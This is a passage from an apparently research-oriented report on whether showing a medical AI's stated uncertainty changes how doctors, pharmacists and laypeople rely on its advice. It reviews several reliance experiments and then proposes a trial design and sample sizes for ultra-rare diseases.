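| Retrieval | Ask with the right documents, with none, and with documents on a similar disease | Confidence falls in the last two conditions about as much as accuracy does |
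| Calibration rewards or SuffiCE | Train on less-rare diseases and test on ultra-rare ones, with more and less evidence | Confidence stays close to accuracy, and both rise with the decisive evidence |
| Rewarding "I don't know" | Use ultra-rare cases that the untrained model gets right as well as ones it gets wrong | Much more abstention on the second kind than on the first |
| TAPS | Fit the classifier and threshold on less-rare diseases, then test on ultra-rare ones | Fewer errors than withholding the same number of answers at random |
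| ConfiDx | Use complete and incomplete notes, including some that doctors left incomplete | Many flags on incomplete notes and few on complete ones |

A remedy can also look good merely by lowering all of the model's confidence estimates, so the evaluator should compare it with a baseline that always states the model's average accuracy on ultra-rare diseases. A remedy that can't beat this baseline reflects only the fact that the model is usually wrong, and it won't help a doctor find the few diagnoses that are right.

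## Measuring whether stated uncertainty changes decisions

Accurate confidence estimates help a patient only if someone acts on them. A doctor who reads "40% sure" may order the same tests as one who reads "90% sure", or may start doubting the model's right answers along with its wrong ones. Researchers need experiments with people to measure these effects, because testing the model alone provides little evidence of how users respond.

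In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios, randomly assigning them either a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked. Working alone, the models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the group without a model. Standard tests of medical knowledge and simulated patients did not predict these failures. The study didn't vary uncertainty, and the models are now old, but users can miss or misread a well-calibrated "40%" just as they can a correct diagnosis.

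### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure it, a researcher asks each participant for an answer, shows the model's advice, and asks again. Two rates summarize the result:

- **Good advice followed:** of the decisions where the participant was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which the participant switched to the model's answer.
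- **Bad advice resisted:** of the decisions where the participant was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which the participant kept the right answer.

Someone who copies everything scores 100% and 0%, and someone who ignores everything scores 0% and 100%. A display of uncertainty should raise one rate without lowering the other by as much. In this imaginary experiment, each group makes 100 decisions of each kind:

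| What participants see | Good advice followed | Bad advice resisted | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 80% | 40% | 120 |
| Advice with the same warning every time | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Advice with informative confidence | 78% | 65% | 143 |

Showing the same warning with every answer makes people more skeptical but no better at judging when to be skeptical. Researchers who measured only whether people resist bad advice would mistake the warning for a success.

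The experiment has to include right and wrong advice in known proportions, because the effect on overall accuracy depends on the mix. Let *g* be the share of decisions where the participant starts wrong and the advice is right, and *b* the share where the participant starts right and the advice is wrong. If participants follow good advice at rate *F* and resist bad advice at rate *R*, then

change in accuracy = *gF* − *b*(1 − *R*)

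(This ignores people who change their minds for other reasons.) The same behavior can therefore help with one set of patients and harm another.

The experiment also needs a group that gets the same advice with no uncertainty stated. People sometimes correct themselves when asked a second time, and in a before-and-after comparison those corrections would look like an effect of the stated uncertainty.

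Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university summary of an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a skin-diagnosis tool when they saw its advice before forming their own opinion. An experiment that always asks participants for their own answer first may therefore underestimate how much people defer to a chatbot they consult before forming an opinion.

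### The effect of "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with laypeople, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these groups saw the plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. Participants in all four groups could search the internet.

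The researchers didn't ask for an answer before the advice, because they had chosen questions that most people couldn't answer unaided. They measured how often the final answer matched the AI's:

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but..." on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but..." on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
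| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Hedges with general wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than the group without AI. The AI was wrong half the time, so this doesn't show that AI help is useless in general.

Agreement with the AI is a loose measure of reliance, because people without AI reached the same answer as the AI 58% of the time. Measuring accuracy separately for right and wrong advice is more informative. Plain answers raised accuracy from 77.9% without AI to 88.5% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% when the AI was wrong.

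Within the two hedged groups, the effect of a hedge on a particular answer was as follows:

| Wording | Correct when the AI was right: no hedge → hedge | Correct when the AI was wrong: no hedge → hedge |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

The first-person wording lowered people's accuracy by three points when the model's answer was right and raised it by eight when the answer was wrong. The general wording lowered it by about 12 points and raised it by 15. People in the first-person group also caught more of the wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6%, compared with 33.0% in the plain group), so seeing some hedged answers may have made them more careful with all answers. This breakdown was exploratory and based on only eight questions.

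The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was right. The experiment therefore measured the effect of hedging, not of calibration. A rough calculation from the first-person figures suggests that, with half of the answers right, hedging only the wrong ones would give an accuracy of about 72%, compared with about 66% for hedging only the right ones. The difference could be larger in practice if users learned that the hedges were reliable.

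The two wordings also suggested different causes for the uncertainty. People who read "It's not clear" were more likely to think that the sources conflicted or the question was hard (51.5%, compared with 41.3% of those who read "I'm not sure"). People who read "I'm not sure" more often blamed the system's own limits (20.7% compared with 7.4%). A parent asking about a rare disease needs to know whether the gap is in the model's knowledge or in medicine. "I'm not sure" is suitable when the model may have failed to recall a fact, and "nobody has measured this" when the fact is known to be missing from the research, though Kim and colleagues didn't test the second phrase.

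Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Reliance was thus 28 points higher for "pretty certain" than for "pretty sure". The range is much wider than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, partly because that experiment measured agreement, which includes people who checked an answer and found it right.

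### Uncertainty for answers, steps and words

A long answer can be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next, so a single hedge at the start may be too crude. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. They showed 192 people answers from GPT-4o-mini to eight yes-or-no medical questions, again with four right and four wrong. Each of the four groups had 48 people:

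- One group saw no uncertainty.
- One saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had stated.
- One saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- One saw words shaded in red according to their token probabilities, with darker red for less probable words.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Answered correctly overall |
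|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, about equally for right and wrong answers, so it made people more trusting without helping them find errors. One likely reason is that most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, even when the answer is false. Those words stay unshaded, which can look like confirmation.

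The diagram of reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but people checked less. They clicked on a source for 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty, and ran fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants treated the diagram as a check. This could be risky for a patient with a rare disease, because the diagram comes from the same model as the answer and can repeat its mistakes.

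None of the displays reliably changed accuracy, even though the percentages for whole answers were fairly informative. The stated uncertainty was 42%, 55%, 75% and 87% for the four wrong answers, and 7%, 21% and 52% for three of the right ones. People who saw these figures still agreed with the wrong answers 55% of the time. Several participants complained that they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. Some may also have misread the bar, which got longer as the answer got less reliable, though the study didn't test this.

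### Why the two experiments differ

The studies' results probably differ mainly because of how each presented the warning. Kim and colleagues replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with the hedge, so participants could not read the answer without seeing it. Villavicencio and colleagues put the percentage below two paragraphs of confident prose that were the same in every group. A reader who has just finished a firm explanation of why a drug causes blood clots may give little weight to a percentage bar below it.

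The participants differed too. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited people who had used language models before, most of whom had a degree. Many said they already knew AI makes mistakes. When shown no uncertainty, they agreed with the AI less often than the plain-answer group in the 2024 experiment (67% compared with 81%) and clicked on sources more often, so a warning could add less to the caution they already had.

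Chance is a less convincing explanation. The group that saw a percentage for the whole answer was four points less accurate than the group that saw none. If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error is roughly seven points either way, which makes a true gain of nine points, like the one from first-person hedges, unlikely. But each experiment used only eight questions, and a different eight could have produced different results.

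Neither experiment was about rare diseases. The eight questions in the 2026 study covered common drugs such as Benadryl and simvastatin, along with ankylosing spondylitis, jock itch and shingles. Kim and colleagues drew on the same public collection of medical questions and selected for difficulty, not rarity. In both studies, a determined participant could find the right answer online. For an ultra-rare disease, the same search may turn up only two case reports, or nothing.

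### Pharmacists who saw the model's uncertainty

Of the clinician studies, a trial with pharmacists most directly tested the effect of displaying uncertainty. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accept or reject each one. The AI was an image-recognition program, not a language model. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI help. For half of the pharmacists, the help included a chart of 50 predictions, which formed a narrow green peak when the program's uncertainty was low and a flat spread when it was high.

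The researchers deliberately included many errors, so the program identified the drug correctly for 79 of the 100 bottles instead of its usual 98%. Its advice was right for 82, because it misidentified three wrongly filled bottles but still advised rejecting them. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision:

| Advice | Bottles | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
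|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly approves the drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly rejects the drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly rejects the drug (false alarm) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrongly approves the drug (false reassurance) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The pharmacists who saw the uncertainty coped better with both kinds of bad advice, but they also rejected more correctly filled bottles that the program had approved, about three more in every 100 bottles. Needless double-checks are a nuisance, but a patient who takes the wrong drug may come to serious harm, so showing the uncertainty could still be worthwhile.

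The figure for false reassurance is very weak evidence because it comes from only two bottles, which gives 30 decisions in each group. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions against 23.

Over all 100 bottles, the pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were slightly less accurate than those who saw only the advice (93.1% compared with 94.2%). If the four kinds of advice had been equally common, the pharmacists who saw the uncertainty would have been more accurate (about 90% compared with 87%). Which group is more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is wrong, so a trial should report each row separately.

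The display's effect on effort is unclear. Lester and colleagues found that pharmacists with the uncertainty chart usually decided faster than those without it. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed eye-tracking data from what appears to be the same trial and found that the chart made pharmacists look longer at the original photographs. The display may be meant to encourage this closer look at the evidence, but Tsai, Kim and colleagues also warn of an added mental burden.

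### Doctors who saw advice without a confidence

Two studies measured doctors' reliance but didn't vary the stated uncertainty. They are useful mainly for showing how large a problem displaying uncertainty would have to solve.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer and cited passages from a system called CORA, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They followed good advice in 110 of 171 decisions (64.3%) and resisted bad advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%).

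The overall gain came largely from the mix of cases, since good advice that could help was more than three times as common as bad advice that could hurt. Suppose specialists in an ultra-rare disease follow good and bad advice at the same rates, but for every 100 patients, the model alone is right about ten and the specialist alone is right about 25. The specialists would gain about six correct diagnoses by following good advice 64.3% of the time and lose about nine by following bad advice 35.4% of the time.

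Citations had a strong association with both rates:

| | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician judged that at least one passage supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| Physician judged that none did | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, the physicians abandoned their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. But the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have judged the passages more favorably, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The study also had no group that reconsidered their answers without advice.

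Chanda and colleagues suggest that people may follow confidence scores, as they do citations, whether or not the scores are valid. Their test was probably easier than one on rare diseases would be, because they used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. Searches on ultra-rare diseases often return only papers on related diseases, and passages from those papers can look like support.

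The other study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), is the only one of these experiments that used rare diseases throughout. At a Chinese hospital, 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first from admission records alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning. Physicians with less experience of blood diseases improved after seeing the suggestions. The hematologists didn't improve significantly, and the reasoning added no significant benefit for anyone.

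When the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians' answers were far more likely to stay the same or get worse, with an odds ratio of 45.9. This ratio is hard to interpret because its 95% interval runs from 6 to 5,868 and the outcome combines physicians who kept their answer with those who abandoned a good one. A list without the right diagnosis can hardly help physicians find it, so most of the effect may be a lack of benefit rather than harm. Counting how many initially right diagnoses the physicians gave up would have separated the two.

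The physicians also rated the model's output as less useful when the right diagnosis was missing, but they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show that anyone noticed the omission before then. The study recommends confidence thresholds and uncertainty labels as safeguards but didn't test them.

Explanations can also increase reliance. According to Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a skin-diagnosis tool. For laypeople, explanations written by a language model brought the largest gain in accuracy when the tool was right (about 13%) and the largest loss when it was wrong (about 21%). Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool was wrong. The experiment varied explanations, not stated confidence, but it suggests that persuasive prose around a hedge may weaken the hedge's effect, especially when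 the reader is a patient or parent.

A system with an abstention threshold withholds some answers, which may also affect decisions. A doctor could take the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is well. Jabbour and colleagues (2025) studied this risk of missed diagnoses when clinicians know that a model's output has been withheld. A trial of withheld answers should therefore compare them with no AI and count missed diagnoses separately from overall accuracy.

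### A trial for rare diseases

None of these experiments tested whether showing people a model's uncertainty about rare diseases changes their decisions. The blood-disease study included relevant patients but did not show the model's uncertainty. The pharmacist trial did show it, but involved no patients. According to the blood-disease paper, published in 2025, no earlier prospective study had tested whether language models improve doctors' diagnoses of rare diseases at all. An earlier trial of stated uncertainty is therefore unlikely, though one may have begun since.

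#### Participants and groups

The main participants should be general practitioners, pediatricians and hospital doctors outside the relevant specialty. They usually see these patients first, and in the blood-disease study the less-experienced doctors had the most to gain. A smaller group of specialists would show whether the display keeps people who start with the right answer from abandoning it. Patients and parents need a separate trial because they already use these tools to make decisions and can't order tests themselves.

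Each participant would work through written cases in one of five randomly assigned groups:

| Group | What participants see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case alone | Shows what people do without AI |
| 2 | The model's answer | Shows the effect of the advice |
| 3 | The answer and its confidence | Shows the effect of stated uncertainty |
| 4 | The answer and a confidence taken at random from another case | Shows whether any warning would do as well |
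| 5 | The answer if its confidence is above a threshold, otherwise a notice that the system has withheld it | Shows whether silence reassures people |

The fourth group is included because random hedges improved accuracy in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If groups 3 and 4 do equally well, the display has made people cautious without helping them identify which answers to doubt. The researchers should first check on other rare diseases that the percentages shown to group 3 are well calibrated, since badly calibrated ones would make the test unfair.

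In every group, half of the participants should commit to an answer before seeing any of the model's output, and the other half should see the output immediately. In the trial for patients and parents, participants should talk to the chatbot freely instead of reading a prepared answer, because Bean and colleagues found that many problems arise during the conversation.

#### Outcomes and harms

The trial's main outcome should be the tests general practitioners order, the referrals they make and the treatments they begin, rather than whether they name the disease. Few will name an ultra-rare disease unaided, so bad advice could overturn hardly any correct diagnoses. They can still make the right decision by ordering a decisive test or referring the patient. The trial should apply the two reliance rates to these actions, and specialists should decide which actions are appropriate for each case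 before anyone takes part.

Some of the cases must involve patients with common diseases that resemble rare ones. Without them, the trial could measure only false reassurance, and a display that made doctors refer every patient would look perfect.

| Action | Harm from a false alarm | Harm from false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Pain, cost and worry from an unneeded biopsy | The decisive test comes months later |
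| Referral | A longer wait for other patients | The patient stays with doctors who don't know the disease |
| Treatment | Side effects from a drug the patient doesn't need | Organ damage before the right treatment begins |

Missing a rare disease and making an unneeded referral are not equally harmful, so the researchers need to set weights for them in advance. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, 50 of them with a rare disease, and the display leads doctors to refer three more of the 50 and 30 more of the other 950. If a missed disease is nine times as bad as an unneeded referral, the display prevents 27 units of harm and causes 30, so it does slightly more harm than good. If a missed disease is 15 times as bad, the display prevents 45 units and is clearly worthwhile. The trial should report results for several weights, and patients should help choose them.

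The trial will have a larger share of patients with rare diseases than an ordinary clinic, so researchers should calculate the rates separately for patients with and without a rare disease, then combine them in the proportions found in a real clinic, as in this example.

#### Number of cases

The number of cases a study needs depends mostly on measuring resistance to bad advice, because few decisions test it. Each group needs about 330 decisions in which the participant starts right and the model is wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resistance from 65% to 75%. Decisions by the same doctor or about the same case tend to be alike, which increases the number needed. If it increases by half, each group needs about 490.

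In the study by Chanda and colleagues, only 48 of 736 decisions were of this kind. At that rate, each group would need about 7,500 decisions, or about 470 doctors with 16 cases each. Researchers can reduce this number by choosing cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. If doctors start with the right action on 40% of those, one decision in five will be of this kind, and each group will need about 2,500 decisions from 155 doctors.

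The cases should cover many diseases, preferably with one patient each. With 100 cases in the pool, about 25 doctors in each group would see each one, and no single disease could determine the result. The pharmacist trial included many decisions but used only two bottles to test its most important question.

Written cases show what doctors intend to do, but they may act differently in a busy clinic. A display that improves decisions on written cases should therefore be tested in real clinics, though that trial would have to be much larger. If doctors miss 22% of rare diseases without the display and 15% with it, each group needs about 480 patients with a rare disease to detect the difference reliably. In a clinic where 5% of patients have one, that means almost 10,000 patients per group, followed for long enough to discover the missed diagnoses.
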